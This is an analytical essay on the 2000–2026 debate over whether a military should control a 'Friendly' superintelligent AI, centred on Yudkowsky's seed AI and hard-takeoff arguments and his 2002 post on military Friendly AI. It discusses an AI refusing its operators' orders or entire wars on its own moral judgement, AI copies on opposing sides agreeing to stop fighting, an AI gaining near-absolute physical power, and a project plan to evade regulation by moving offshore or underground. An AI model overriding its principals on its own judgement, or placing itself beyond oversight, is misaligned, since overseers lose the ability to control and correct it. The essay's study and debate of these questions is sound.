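# Military control of a friendly superintelligent AI: the arguments for and against, from 2000 to 2026

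## Seed AI, Friendly AI and the people who debated them around 2000

Around 2000, a small circle of programmers, scientists and futurists began to argue on internet mailing lists about who should build the first AI to surpass humans. They expected such an AI to improve its own design and become a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Some of them hoped to build it privately, and one worked for a company that did research for the Pentagon. This made it a fairly concrete question whether a team about to build such an AI should answer to the military.

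Versions of the question returned between 2024 and 2026, when writers proposed government projects to build superintelligence and the Pentagon argued with an AI company over how the military could use its AI. The people who debated the question around 2000 had no such AI systems and reasoned from a theory of how a self-improving AI would develop. Their views on military control are hard to understand without that theory.

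### Seed AI, hard takeoff and Friendly AI

A seed AI is an AI that starts below human level and improves its own design until it surpasses that level. It has to understand its own workings well enough to change them, and each change has to make it better at finding the next. Eliezer Yudkowsky was twenty-one when he published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a design document of nearly book length. It treats seed AI as background and refers readers to his *General Intelligence and Seed AI* for the full explanation. The nearest precedent he could cite was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Eurisko consisted almost entirely of rules of thumb, some of which rewrote the others. Many of the rewrites produced errors, but Eurisko discarded those and carried on. Yudkowsky counted it as a first attempt at a seed AI "in a sense", though it had no general intelligence.

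In a hard takeoff, an AI rises from roughly human level to superintelligence too fast for outsiders to intervene. Yudkowsky's glossary gives the time as days or hours. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) later laid out reasons for expecting this in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They conceded that the rate is hard to estimate, because each improvement makes the AI a better researcher, but the easy improvements go first, so returns may diminish. They still leaned towards a fast rise, for two reasons. If software is the bottleneck, there may be a glut of hardware by the time someone writes the right software, enough to run many copies at high speed. And evolution did not optimise humans for intelligence, so there is no special reason for progress to stall at the human level.

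Yudkowsky also had a reason for planning around a hard takeoff that does not depend on its being likely. Someone forecasting the revenue of a toll bridge is being cautious if she assumes half the expected traffic. The engineer is being cautious if he assumes ten times the traffic, most of it heavy trucks. An AI that stays benevolent through a takeoff of a few hours will probably manage a slow one too, and the reverse does not follow. (He did in fact think the fast case the most likely.)

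Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for an AI that its makers build to be benevolent and to stay benevolent as it improves itself. He thought little of lists of prohibitions. He considered getting a particular decision right a smaller problem than building an AI that can learn what is right. The problem unique to the field, in his view, was building one that *wants* to learn it. Roughly, he proposed an AI that treats its current goals as hypotheses about something outside itself, labelled "Friendliness", rather than as correct by definition. It treats what its programmers tell it as evidence about that thing. Because its current goals might be mistaken, it has no motive to defend them against correction. Ideally, it would end up doing the right thing even if all its programmers had been wrong. In *Military Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2002) wondered whether anyone could explain to a general how such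 an AI differs from an obedient tool.

The design assumed an AI that could read and rewrite its own goals. Yudkowsky listed the alternative, which included "self-opaque neural nets", among the assumptions too optimistic to rely on, because such an AI would lack the skill to resist its programmers' changes. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks that developers train with examples and feedback, and nobody can directly read the goals that result. The circle's claims about how military work would affect an AI therefore need new tests on these systems.

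### Why the choice of builder looked final

If a hard takeoff happened, the first seed AI to go through it would have no rival near its level. Yudkowsky expected it to develop nanotechnology, machinery that builds things at the molecular scale, and so to hold, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". Its values would then tend to last. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues illustrate this with Gandhi, who does not want to kill people and so would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to. An AI that can foresee the results of rewriting itself should likewise keep its goals, whether they are good or bad. A defence ministry can replace a contractor whose first aircraft disappoints, but Yudkowsky's planning assumption for the first AI to pass human level was that its makers had to avoid every unrecoverable error.

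Some people objected that a truly friendly AI would never take so much power, even temporarily. Yudkowsky replied that possessing physical power is different from exercising a dictator's power over people. He argued that humans have good reason to limit one another's power because they evolved a tendency to abuse it, but that an AI need not have that tendency. This argument applies only to the AI. A general who could give it binding orders would still be human, so even someone who accepts the argument has to ask who can command the AI.

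*Creating Friendly AI* proposes one safeguard, "controlled ascent", that would make a takeoff somewhat less final. If a young AI's self-improvement suddenly accelerated, the AI would stop or slow down and consult its programmers. This would give them more time, but it would also let whoever the programmers answer to decide whether to resume, which makes the question of military control more pressing.

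### The lists and the people on them

The Extropians list was the older of the circle's two main mailing lists. When Yudkowsky (1999) introduced a list of his own, he described the Extropians list's favourite topics as spectacular technology, "anarchocapitalistic ethics" and debates over policy in the remote future. He also passed on a complaint that it gave too little attention to what to do now. Readers with those interests were unlikely to start out with a favourable view of government agencies.

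SL4 split off from it. The name is short for "Shock Level Four", the most startling tier of future technology. A member recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that Yudkowsky wanted somewhere to discuss that tier coherently. The main subject there was whether advanced AI would be safe or dangerous by default. In this circle, the Singularity meant the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence and what follows from it. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the first SL4 message to 6 February 2000 and the founding of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) to 27 July of that year. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded SIAI to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and in 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In a note added to *The Plan to Singularity* after the founding,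 Yudkowsky gives the job of designing the seed AI to a private research team.

Ben Goertzel, chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind and later the builder of a system called Novamente, was one list member who did not accept the theory. He pictured much slower progress. In a message of October 2000, Yudkowsky reported that Goertzel seemed to expect a Friendly AI that would gain intelligence gradually and go on working inside a human economy. If Goertzel was right, other firms and governments would have time to react, and the first builder would have a lead but could not settle the outcome alone. Yudkowsky hoped to change his mind, or failing that to persuade him to design for the fast case anyway. Goertzel took at least part of the programme seriously, and in March 2002 he posted a rough draft on Friendly AI for his book about Novamente (Goertzel 2002, *Novamente goal system*).

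Eugen Leitl, a critic of Yudkowsky's plans on the Extropians list, told him of AI, "If you make it, it's most assuredly yours." Leitl also thought that any seed AI that took off would by default be a "Blight", the hostile superintelligence in a Vernor Vinge novel. In a June reply to Leitl, Yudkowsky (2002) denied that the maker had to leave a personal stamp on the AI. He wrote that solving that problem was part of the work, and that the result could be exactly the same as if any other sufficiently competent project had done it.

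The case against military control depends on who was right in that exchange. If a well-designed AI does not take on its makers' aims, then generals are objectionable only to the extent that they are incompetent or interfere with the design. If Leitl was right about ownership, an army that funds the AI also gives it the army's aims. And if he was right about the Blight, nobody should build such an AI, whether or not they are in the military.

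Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, held instead that the key to safety was to control the values that reinforce an AI's learning, in a passage that Yudkowsky (2002) quotes in a December reply. He also wanted governments to regulate AI. The fifth person, Stephen Reed, worked at Cycorp, a company in Austin, Texas, where he managed several projects for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

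The circle was marginal to AI research at the time. In June 2002, Hal, a member of the Extropians mailing list, said Yudkowsky believed he had a path to AI within possibly a few years. Hal added that, as far as he knew, no mainstream AI researchers had endorsed the approach.

### Military money in AI

Some members of the Extropians list found the idea of military AI alarming. In September 2000, FWP called it a possible nightmare and asked what it would mean if armed forces were already racing each other. The next month, Molloy (2000) pointed out that DARPA was funding the Golem Project, a robotics project at Brandeis University, and guessed that most such military involvement was hidden. He offered no evidence for this, but the publicly known involvement was already large and long-standing.

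DARPA's most ambitious effort had been the Strategic Computing programme, which ran from 1983 to 1993 and which Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, describe as a "quest for machine intelligence". The agency set out to advance chips, computer architecture and AI software together, and it tied the research to military applications, including a self-driving land vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a battle management system. The programme cost about a billion dollars. It advanced computing but did not produce machine intelligence. Roland and Shiman found that even its veterans disagreed about its goals and achievements, although most of them believed it had made a historic contribution to computer development.

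The Pentagon had tried for ten years, with a large budget, and had come nowhere near building an AI that could redesign itself, which was awkward for anyone who feared military AI in 2000. Its money had still shaped the field. Fikes and Garvey, surveying DARPA's influence for *AI Magazine*, name its steady funding as one of the causes of several decades of progress in knowledge representation, which means writing down facts in a form that a computer can reason with.

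Cycorp did that kind of work. In the mid-1980s, work began on its system, Cyc, to express common sense in formal logic, largely by hand. Reed (2002) introduced himself to SL4 in May and reported that Cyc held over 100,000 terms and more than a million facts. One of Cycorp's DARPA projects aimed to make it easier for people to add knowledge. Another supplied a vocabulary to help partners' software find relationships in text about counter-terrorism. The company's first product, Cyc-Secure, worked out how an adversary might break into a computer network, and a "strategic military facility" was already using it.

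In the same message, Reed outlined how Cyc could become a seed AI. Cycorp would first extend Cyc's vocabulary until Cyc could describe its own behaviour, then let the stored knowledge govern that behaviour, and finally develop that behaviour into the seed AI. Reed acknowledged that Cyc did not yet have goal-directed behaviour, reinforcement learning or self-modifying code, and that without goals and self-modification it was not a seed AI.

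In a later message to SL4, Reed (2005) wrote that Cycorp organised its tasks around the needs of its sponsored projects, though management tried hard to make those tasks serve the company's own AI goal. Roland and Shiman were more irritated with their sponsor, DARPA, because of their experience writing a history the agency had commissioned. DARPA's agents insisted on a manuscript the agency would find acceptable, while Duke University, which employed Roland and Shiman, insisted that they be free to report what they found. A new office director eventually withdrew the money, reasoning that a favourable history would look like a whitewash and an unfavourable one would help the agency's enemies. The experience taught Roland and Shiman how layers of bureaucracy can distort a project's purposes, and left them sympathetic to the computer researchers they were studying. The dispute was over a book,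 so it is weak evidence about AI, but it does show a sponsor putting pressure on a result without anyone having sinister intentions.

People on SL4 had discussed the military before Reed arrived. In a March 2001 thread on military applications, Rogers (2001) argued that sufficiently capable machines would cost far more than human soldiers. Jimmy Wales objected that they would be cheap after another twenty or thirty years of falling computer prices. Rogers answered that so much else would have changed by then that current military doctrine would be largely obsolete. In this exchange, both men compared machines with soldiers on price and did not address who should hold authority over a superintelligence.

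### Regulation, ownership and use

People who discuss "government control" of AI often shift between several kinds of government involvement. One is regulation, in which a government sets rules for developers it does not own. By 2003 Hibbard was arguing for regulation. He opposed both the prohibition that Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had advocated and the unregulated development that Hibbard attributed to SIAI and most of SL4. *Creating Friendly AI* puts a minus sign beside regulation in its list of policies.

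Ownership means that the state builds the AI or directs the people who do, and the agency in charge can be civilian. In a June 2002 message, *Albus / NIST / RMA*, Reed wrote that general AI "may well come out of NIST" if the rest of the world did nothing. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a civilian agency in the US Department of Commerce.

Military use means that armed forces operate the system, whoever made it. For example, the military used Cyc-Secure, a private company's product. Research funding, DARPA's usual role, is a weaker connection, since a sponsor can pay for a project without owning the company or using the result.

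A person can consistently favour one of these arrangements and fear another. Hibbard wanted governments to regulate AI, but he also expected that governments building their own AI would give it the values of political and military power. The arrangements also differ in how much control they give generals. A team inside a military project answers to them through the chain of command, which passes orders down from a head of state. A company that sells to the armed forces answers to them only as far as its contract requires, and a company under civilian regulation need not answer to them at all.

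## The plan for a private project, 2000 to 2002

Yudkowsky's circle mostly hoped that governments would not notice its plans to build an AI. *The Plan to Singularity*, which Yudkowsky wrote in 1999 and 2000, before SIAI existed, set out the technologies, people and money needed to create a smarter-than-human AI. He wanted the AI finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, through war. An AI that could prevent this had to be ready before anyone had the weapons. By this reasoning, a well-meaning government might get everyone killed by delaying the AI a few years.

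### Staying out of the government's way

Yudkowsky thought the easiest and safest route would need rich supporters in Silicon Valley, volunteers to work on open-source code (which anyone may read and improve), and supercomputer suppliers who either believed in the project or turned a blind eye when it was time to run the final program. It would also need "no interference from politicians" and no fad television programmes about the Singularity. He thought all this was probably impossible, because it required that hardly anyone outside a technophile minority hear of the idea and believe it. For money he looked to private foundations and, later, to Silicon Valley millionaires.

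Yudkowsky wrote that if politicians did interfere, the project should oppose regulation of AI and evade any that passed. He thought a complete and enforceable ban was unlikely in the United States unless the Singularity became a major public issue. He expected milder measures, such as bans on government funding or rules requiring public disclosure. But he could think of a few laws, which he declined to describe, that would be inconvenient enough to push the project to Australia or, if necessary, China, so he wanted backups of all its materials in several offshore locations. He saw "some slight chance" that a visible readiness to leave would also persuade legislators that a ban would only send the industry abroad. If there was a complete ban, he wanted the project to be able to go underground, with anonymous programmers submitting encrypted code.

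He prepared similarly for patents and export rules on encryption. He preferred to fight in court first, but if the law barred the project from developing some component, programmers overseas could write it anonymously, and users' computers could download it from Chinese or Russian servers. He did want the state to provide police protection, since some opponents might break the law. He suggested putting the project's offices where the police were too principled to "look the other way".

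In this plan, the government is a regulator to avoid. A team that leaves one country to escape its rules still has to work in another state's territory. When Yudkowsky discussed a move to China, he considered what America would lose, but not whether the Chinese government might take over the project.

The founding of SIAI in July 2000 made much of the plan obsolete. In an added note, Yudkowsky gave the work to a private research team. He now understood seed AI better and thought it might take fewer resources than he had supposed, so the project might not need an open-source industry behind it. He kept the older strategy as a fallback. He had already dropped a scheme to run the final program across the internet, largely because it would have made a tempting target for regulation or protest. The private team was less exposed, but far fewer outsiders would see its code.

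An argument on the Extropians list that September shows how far the dislike of coercion went. Leitl said he would "literally nuke individual facilities" if the AI under construction there posed a convincing threat. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Eugene's nuclear threat*, asked whether Leitl was so sure he knew better than the people running them. In a follow-up less than an hour later, he admitted that he was not "screamingly enthusiastic" about trusting the competence of whoever built the first AI. But he thought any system of coercion would make things worse, and he added, "We are all free-enterprisers here, I hope". He thought all he could do was write up what he knew about Friendly AI and try to be first.

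### Why a nonprofit, and why no regulator

That message appealed to convictions he assumed the list shared. *Creating Friendly AI*, nine months later, gave reasons. Yudkowsky argued there that a nonprofit can add safeguards long before the AI is clever enough to need them, let the AI avoid anything that looks even slightly unfriendly, and pursue the last tenth of the job even if that takes nine-tenths of the effort. A company has to sell something, he argued, so its researchers may have little time for safety, and its customers may not want a very scrupulous product, such as a data-mining system that argues with the chief executive about layoffs.

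He therefore asked less of companies than of SIAI, which meant to build its safeguards two or more steps before the AI needed them. A company that seriously expected its AI to pass human level should build the structural safeguards one step ahead, and supply the tenth of the moral content that gives nine-tenths of the benefit. Under this lower standard, a company that suddenly found itself in a hard takeoff would have a lot of work to do before its AI was even nominally ready, and it might not be able to slow the AI down for long enough to finish.

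Yudkowsky did not include armed forces in this comparison, but the reasoning about companies seems to apply to them. Armed forces also want a working product, and an officer may have no more patience with a system that argues than a chief executive would. Elsewhere in the book, he imagined a Friendly AI of roughly human ability in nanotechnology that could work enthusiastically on defences while "flatly refusing" to develop weapons.

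Yudkowsky argued against regulation on the grounds that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to solve the problems of Friendly AI. A committee, or Congress, would enforce whatever its members found most plausible. He had heard many proposals for compulsory features, and every one involved something "unbreakable" or "nonremovable". His own AI was supposed to rewrite itself and to treat its programmers' statements as evidence that might be wrong. Someone who thought of AI as a captive with an urge to dominate would see these features as loopholes and close them.

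He thought a review board would do some good if it was more competent than at least one of the leading projects, even if it understood Friendly AI no better than the average researcher. But the board might also cause chaos by imposing its ideas on all the other projects, and he preferred to trust the competition between projects.

Yudkowsky thought even a correct theory would be hard to enforce by law. The Foresight Guidelines on nanotechnology recommended that a self-replicating device encrypt its own blueprint, so that any copying error would scramble it. An inspector could check for that fairly easily and, with more trouble, could check whether an AI contained the structures Yudkowsky prescribed. But he saw no way to verify that the programmers had avoided rationalising when they told the AI what was right. He compared such a law to one requiring programmers to write modular code, because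 programmers who do not understand the idea will write code that only looks modular. He preferred informal pressure from people able to judge a project as a whole, and he expected any regulations that Congress adopted to be "completely unworkable". Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, called this neglect of the political process a fundamental error.

The plan depends heavily on the claim that the brightest researchers will lead, which Yudkowsky himself weakened in the same chapter. He reasoned that as computers get faster, building an AI takes less genius, but making it Friendly stays just as hard. With enough computing power, any good hacker might be able to build one. If funding then matters more than intelligence, safety depends on how widely AI researchers accept a workable theory of Friendliness. The leading project may then be the richest one, and few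 organisations can outspend a large state's defence ministry.

The argument also applies only to regulation. A government laboratory that hired the brightest researchers and left them alone would meet its conditions as well as SIAI could.

### The ordering argument

Yudkowsky had a different objection to banning AI. Bill Joy had written that "we" must give up the most dangerous technologies, and Yudkowsky answered that no such "we" existed. If humanity were united enough to renounce AI, it could end world hunger more easily. He argued that the United States and most other countries might ban AI, but computers would keep improving, and AI would come within reach of countries outside the ban, then of smaller factions, and eventually of "a lone hacker in a basement". Meanwhile, the ban would drive AI projects out of public view and give the advantage to groups less likely to know or care about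 Friendly AI.

In June 2002 Leitl proposed something milder on the Extropians list. Leitl regarded experiments with self-improving AI as potentially lethal to people who still depended on biology and a fragile ecology. He wanted to reduce the rate of the most dangerous ones and, in the meantime, develop technologies that would make people less vulnerable. Ames (2002), another list member, called this "totally impractical" in a world with millions of computers. On 9 June, Yudkowsky replied that an attempt to slow AI down would hold back:

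- universities and nonprofits sooner than companies;
- companies sooner than armed forces;
- researchers in liberal democracies sooner than those in rogue states.

This is three separate comparisons, not a single ranking from nonprofits to rogue states. The last compares countries rather than organisations, so it does not show whether a democracy's army would slow down before a dictatorship's companies. Together with *Creating Friendly AI*, the comparisons form an argument that restraint affects developers unequally. It most affects those who depend on public goodwill or obey the law, who are also the most likely to take care. Any restraint short of a complete, enforceable ban therefore shifts the lead towards less careful developers. In a hard takeoff the leader determines the outcome, so partial restraint could be worse than none.

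The first comparison has some support in the book, where Yudkowsky writes that philanthropic funding depends more on public approval than commercial funding does. The third follows from what he wrote about bans. He gave no reason for the second in the message. A plausible one is that armed forces can work in secret and governments write exemptions for them. But his earlier plan suggests the opposite, because he had expected American opponents of AI to win bans on government funding. If those bans covered the defence budget, they would stop DARPA's projects but not a private company's. A government can also cancel its own programme more easily than it can police everyone else's.

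The argument also depends on how soon AI could be built. Hal Finney pointed out in the same thread that Yudkowsky and Leitl both assumed significant progress towards AI fairly soon, and that there was little evidence of it. He cited the recent publicity about the "massively failing Cyc project". If AI was many decades off, a few years of restraint in 2002 would hardly have changed who built it first, and there was less need to hurry.

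The argument is against restraint and does not in itself favour private builders over public ones. A reader who takes the third comparison seriously could conclude that a democracy's armed forces should build the AI before a rogue state does, though Yudkowsky did not draw that conclusion. He offered the comparisons without numbers, and formal models of AI races came later.

### Leitl's objection and the reply

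Leitl's main complaint was that nobody could be trusted with such a project. He liked AI "just fine", but not AI above the human level in a runaway loop, with people reduced to observers. He feared that, in words Yudkowsky quoted, "a very small group" would write its own idea of consensus into the AI and rule through a "despot proxy". He thought absolute control was evil whoever exercised it. He did not trust Yudkowsky to build such an AI, "nor do I trust anybody who goes on two legs with this".

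Leitl's ban would apply to the military as much as to programmers, but he was vague about how to enforce it. He wrote that his only instructions for an AI about to take off would be an emergency shutdown or the "liberal application of high explosive", followed by a report to the "Turing police", who hunt down illegal AIs in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*. He wanted to leave enforcement for later, but Yudkowsky called it the crux of the entire issue and pressed him for a concrete scenario. Leitl admitted that he had none. A few days later Rafal Smigrodzki, another participant, remarked that even nuclear weapons projects could go unnoticed in some autocratic states. Finding and stopping an AI project in such a place would take spies and probably soldiers, so the ban may need the military to enforce it.

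Yudkowsky accepted the worry about small groups. When humanity's whole future is at stake, he wrote, "ANY personal influence is 'undue influence'". He argued that a good design removes that influence. The AI would examine its programmers' moral conclusions, rather than simply copy them, and work out how the programmers reach and improve them. It would learn that process in terms that are not specific to the programmers, who would serve only as sample humans. If Leitl was saner than Yudkowsky, the AI should have no special reason to prefer Yudkowsky, whoever had built it. Once mature, it would refuse any request from its programmers that it would refuse from a stranger.

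In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky illustrates how this could work with an imaginary planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both ultimately want fewer accidents. An AI built by Dexters could learn this shared aim, look at the accident figures and direct everyone to the left, so its makers' party would have no lasting effect on it.

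If the reply holds, it also applies to military projects, because Yudkowsky's phrase "any other sufficiently competent project group" does not exclude them. SIAI's only reason for going first would then be that it was more competent or more careful.

An army's reasons for wanting the result are harder to see. A general who had paid for this AI would have no more authority over it than a citizen of the enemy country, and it might refuse to work on weapons. A ministry that understood the design would have a strong reason to change it, and the reply offers little protection against that. According to Yudkowsky, the AI learns from its programmers that they hold no privileged position, but programmers who believe that their commander does hold one could teach it that instead. The road example does not help much here, because two armies at war want each other to lose, so they have no shared aim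 that would let evidence like accident figures settle their disagreement.

Yudkowsky argued that a young AI might absorb a distorted belief from mistaken teaching, but would test and correct it as it grew up. This works if the builders leave the AI free to correct what they taught it. In *Military Friendly AI*, written the same month, he warned that commanders who wanted a docile tool might cripple that growth. A "sufficiently competent" team therefore needs both technical skill and the freedom to build an AI that the team's superiors cannot command.

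A private team is not under military command, but it also has fewer people watching it. *Creating Friendly AI* discusses what should happen if a project found itself in the middle of a hard takeoff while the public was still likely to panic. Yudkowsky wanted the project to call SIAI's planned adviser on Friendliness, and he wanted the adviser to tell no one else, "including me", to avoid a disastrous interruption. A handful of people would then be making the last corrections in secret, which is close to what Leitl feared. The reply to Leitl assumes that the design already works, but the team would still be finding out whether it did while making those corrections.

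### Smart weapons on SL4

When SL4 members discussed military applications in March 2001, they mostly had in mind machines much simpler than a superintelligent AI. Jimmy Wales disputed the price of robot soldiers and described a heavy machine gun with an automatic mode like the one on his camera. The soldier would pull the trigger and spray bullets, and the gun would time each shot to hit enemies and miss friends. Wales was not asking for "a full-blown AI", but the gun would need good vision and a lot of work to reduce false positives.

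Rogers thought even this impractical. Soldiers fire machine guns at many things besides people, and an enemy could exploit whatever the gun would not fire at. People often cannot tell friend from enemy at arm's length, let alone at a thousand metres. An enemy might wear the soldier's own uniform, or wear civilian clothes and hide his weapon when the soldier aimed at him, so that the gun would classify him as a non-combatant. The gun would also have to identify its target and move the barrel within a few hundredths of a second, while muzzle blast and recoil disrupted its sensors. No single soldier would carry a weapon of that calibre.

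Rogers also doubted that more computing power would change much. According to him, the most advanced American targeting systems then in testing typically ran on old, slow processors, because these were already fast enough. Computers could give instructions faster than machinery could follow them. The limits were instead the strength, weight and heat resistance of materials, and most military advances came from better materials and mechanical engineering.

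His points about telling friend from enemy were strong for 2001. The point about processors was weaker, since it only showed that existing weapons had no use for more computing power. A machine that could plan a campaign or design a new weapon would use far more. Wales came closer to considering such uses when he said he saw military uses for AI "all the way up the chain", because machines could supply clear-headed thought on the battlefield. Rogers took this to mean that machines would keep evaluating sensor data, controlling fire and giving advice, as they already did. "Humans will still pull the trigger", he wrote. In this picture humans still gave the orders and carried them out, so neither man had to ask who should command the AI.

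## Yudkowsky's June 2002 argument about military work on Friendly AI

In *Military Friendly AI*, posted to SL4 on 27 June 2002, Yudkowsky considered an AI that would advise a battlefield commander or control a weapon itself. He decided that his theory gave him no grounds for concluding that developing a Friendly AI for the military was too dangerous to consider, though he would have liked to reach that conclusion. He added that he did not intend to build military AI himself.

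Yudkowsky concedes a point to Stephen Reed of Cycorp in the post. As Yudkowsky puts it, if people of conscience can become soldiers, obey orders and write weapons software, a Friendly AI should be able to do the same in its childhood without coming to harm. He summarizes Reed's view only briefly, and the surrounding reasoning is Yudkowsky's own.

### Why fighting need not harm the AI

Moral damage is lasting harm to an AI's values caused by what people made it do, or told it, while it was immature. Yudkowsky accepted that killing for what seem like good reasons might corrupt a human, but he could not see how it would corrupt a Friendly AI, provided the researcher honestly believed the work was right.

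A soldier who has killed has a motive to believe that the killing was right, and he may get used to killing. *Creating Friendly AI* describes an AI that treats its goals as hypotheses, which suggests that it would have no such motive and would not treat having fired a weapon as evidence that firing it was right. If a researcher sincerely but wrongly told it that a war was just, it would fight because of that statement, but it could later trace the researcher's error. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI that had fought in an unjust war as an infant should, on growing up, say "Oops" and get over it.

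This claim concerns only the AI's values. Someone could agree with everything Yudkowsky says about the AI and still oppose the work because of the people the AI would kill.

The comparison with soldiers may show that a decent person can do military work, but it does not show that the work leaves him unchanged, and Yudkowsky thought it might change him. His confidence about the AI rests on how it differs from a soldier, so it depends on whether his account of how the AI learns is right.

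Ben Goertzel had described a different kind of learning on the same list four days earlier. He expected an AI to pick up many patterns of thought implicitly, by interacting with others in a shared environment. Asked what algorithm could do this, he compared the process to learning a physical procedure, except that the AI would learn abstract procedures for thinking. Goertzel was not writing about the military, but an AI that learned this way from soldiers might pick up their habits of mind along with the task, even if they were honest with it.

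Yudkowsky acknowledged possible objections to the people involved. The researcher might suffer a total moral breakdown, or perhaps nobody who attempted such an "ethical juggling act" could be trusted to build the AI. He treated these objections as separate from the question of whether combat itself harms the AI. In his design, however, the researcher is a main source of evidence about right and wrong. Someone who builds weapons for years may sincerely come to believe whatever makes the work bearable. He would then mislead the AI even while being honest with it, and the outcome would depend on the AI's ability to correct his errors later.

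### What would do permanent damage

According to Yudkowsky, telling a Friendly AI something you do not believe yourself would permanently damage it, as would giving it bad content or feedback for the mechanisms it uses to correct itself and grow morally.

Lying to the AI and giving it bad feedback both interfere with its means of repairing its mistakes. The AI can later examine a researcher's reasons for an honest mistake, but if he lies, the reasoning it tries to reconstruct never took place. Bad feedback may do more harm, since an AI that people correct every time it raises a sound objection could learn that it is wrong to object.

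Military secrecy makes the honesty condition harder to apply. A researcher may have to pass on what his superiors say about an enemy or a target without being able to check it. If they lied to him, he would still be telling the AI what he believed. Yudkowsky does not discuss this case. If the AI can trace the statement only as far as the researcher, it will learn only that he trusted his superiors, and it may need access to classified files to learn more.

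In one passage of the post, the AI is ordered to fight in a war that the researcher thinks is unjust. He tells the AI this, but says it should fight anyway to keep the project's funding, and that it will eventually grow up and save more lives than it took. He asks it not to second-guess his ethics because it is still too young. Yudkowsky thought that only a very alien mind could go along with this and suffer no moral after-effects, and he wrote that "an AI is that alien."

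The order meets the honesty condition because the researcher believes it. It is harder to reconcile with the feedback condition, because he is asking the AI to set aside the faculty that would let it notice he is wrong. There is a case for this with a very young AI, whose moral objections may well be errors. But later in the post, Yudkowsky warns that military researchers would probably offer the AI rationalisations for a war, and that this could cripple its development. The researcher's argument that killing people is acceptable because it keeps the grant coming looks a lot like a rationalisation, particularly since the grant pays his salary.

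The two passages may be compatible if the order only delays when the AI may question the researcher's ethics. Someone then has to decide when the AI is mature enough to do so, and in a military project that person's superiors may prefer to prolong the delay. The post gives no test for deciding.

### The AI that refuses

Yudkowsky's main worry was that a military project would not let its AI grow up. He illustrated this with a scenario he called "somewhat contrived", in which SIAI asked its main AI to produce small AIs, unable to improve themselves, that SIAI could sell for jobs such as targeting advertisements. If a customer complained that his AI refused to target cigarette ads, SIAI would refund his money and hold "an enormous celebration".

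The refusal would mean that the AI had found and corrected a flaw in its programmers' moral arguments. Yudkowsky thought this unlikely so early in an AI's development. But if moral rationalisation leaves any trace that an AI can detect through a keyboard or microphone, the AI might start correctly second-guessing its programmers much sooner than they expected. He would have considered this a milestone in the history of technology, although an ordinary software company would have treated it as a bug.

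He suspected that researchers on a military project would react quite differently if their AI refused to fight in certain wars. At first they would overrule it, relying on their still superior intelligence, and lose a major opportunity to encourage the ability. They would probably also give it rationalisations for the war and for continuing to act as a tool, which could cripple its moral development by attacking the parts responsible for "healing mistakes". If the AI saw through the rationalisations and still refused, the researchers might alter it directly to make it comply, which Yudkowsky thought would definitely break the development of Friendliness.

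Yudkowsky traced all this to commanders not seeing the difference between building a tool and building a mind. A mind may refuse its user's purpose because it has concluded that the purpose is wrong, whereas a tool that refuses is broken. His theory was compatible with building a "soldier of conscience", who would die before fighting for the wrong side, as long as the researcher believed in that ideal. It was incompatible with building weapons. Armies already expect soldiers to refuse plainly unlawful orders, but few would accept a soldier who reserves the right to judge the whole war.

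The cigarette example is easy partly because SIAI's staff would already agree with the AI about smoking. Officers who believe in their war would not have that reason to think a refusal was correct. The AI might have misidentified the enemy or misunderstood its instructions, and the officers might be unable to tell such a mistake from conscience. Overruling the AI would sometimes be sensible, but Yudkowsky's argument rules out training it to stop refusing before anyone has found out why it refused. An army could take the AI out of action and study it, which is roughly what SIAI does in the example when it refunds the customer.

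A refund is cheap, but an army that loses its AI command adviser mid-battle may also lose soldiers. The army therefore has stronger reasons than an advertiser to make sure the AI never refuses again.

Yudkowsky conceded that companies pose the same danger. He wrote that it can arise wherever the developers answer to a higher authority that "cares about X more than the Singularity". For a company, X could be profit. By this standard, the cigarette customer is as dangerous as a general if he is important enough to the developer. The standard also applies to a charity whose largest donor wants a demonstration by the end of the year.

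After this concession, the two differ only in degree, though the difference could still be large. A company can turn down a military customer's terms, as Anthropic did in 2026, while a team inside the chain of command has to persuade its superiors or disobey them. But a general who understood the argument could protect the team from pressure that a struggling company could not resist. Yudkowsky's objection was to a kind of supervision that he thought military projects were likely to have, based on what he knew of them as an outsider.

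### Two copies on opposite sides

Yudkowsky illustrated how a mind differs from a weapon by imagining that one laboratory built a combat Friendly AI and two countries used copies of it against each other. Two armies can fire identical missiles at each other, but he strongly suspected that at least one copy of the AI would stop fighting if the two could communicate. He cited the economist Robin Hanson on why "meta-rational agents cannot agree to disagree".

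This draws on a theorem that Robert Aumann published in 1976. Suppose two people start with the same probabilities for everything, learn different things, and then each estimate how likely some claim is. If their estimates are common knowledge (each person knows both, knows that the other knows both, and so on without end), the estimates must be equal.

To prove this, let M be the smallest set of situations that is commonly known to contain the true one. Within M, the first person would arrive at the same estimate, *p*, whatever she had observed, because otherwise her estimate would not be common knowledge. The probability of the claim given M is the average of her estimates over everything she might have observed, so it is also *p*. By the same reasoning, this probability equals the second person's estimate, *q*, so *p* = *q*.

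Copies of an AI are better candidates for this kind of agreement than most pairs of humans. They start with the same design and presumably the same initial probabilities, and each knows a good deal about how the other reasons. Suppose two copies, working for opposing countries at war, consider whether the first country's victory would be better for humanity. Each starts with what its own side has told it, and they exchange estimates and evidence until they agree. If they conclude that it probably would be, the second country's copy has no reason to keep fighting, and if they conclude that it probably wouldn't, the first country's copy should stop. They might also agree that neither side should be fighting.

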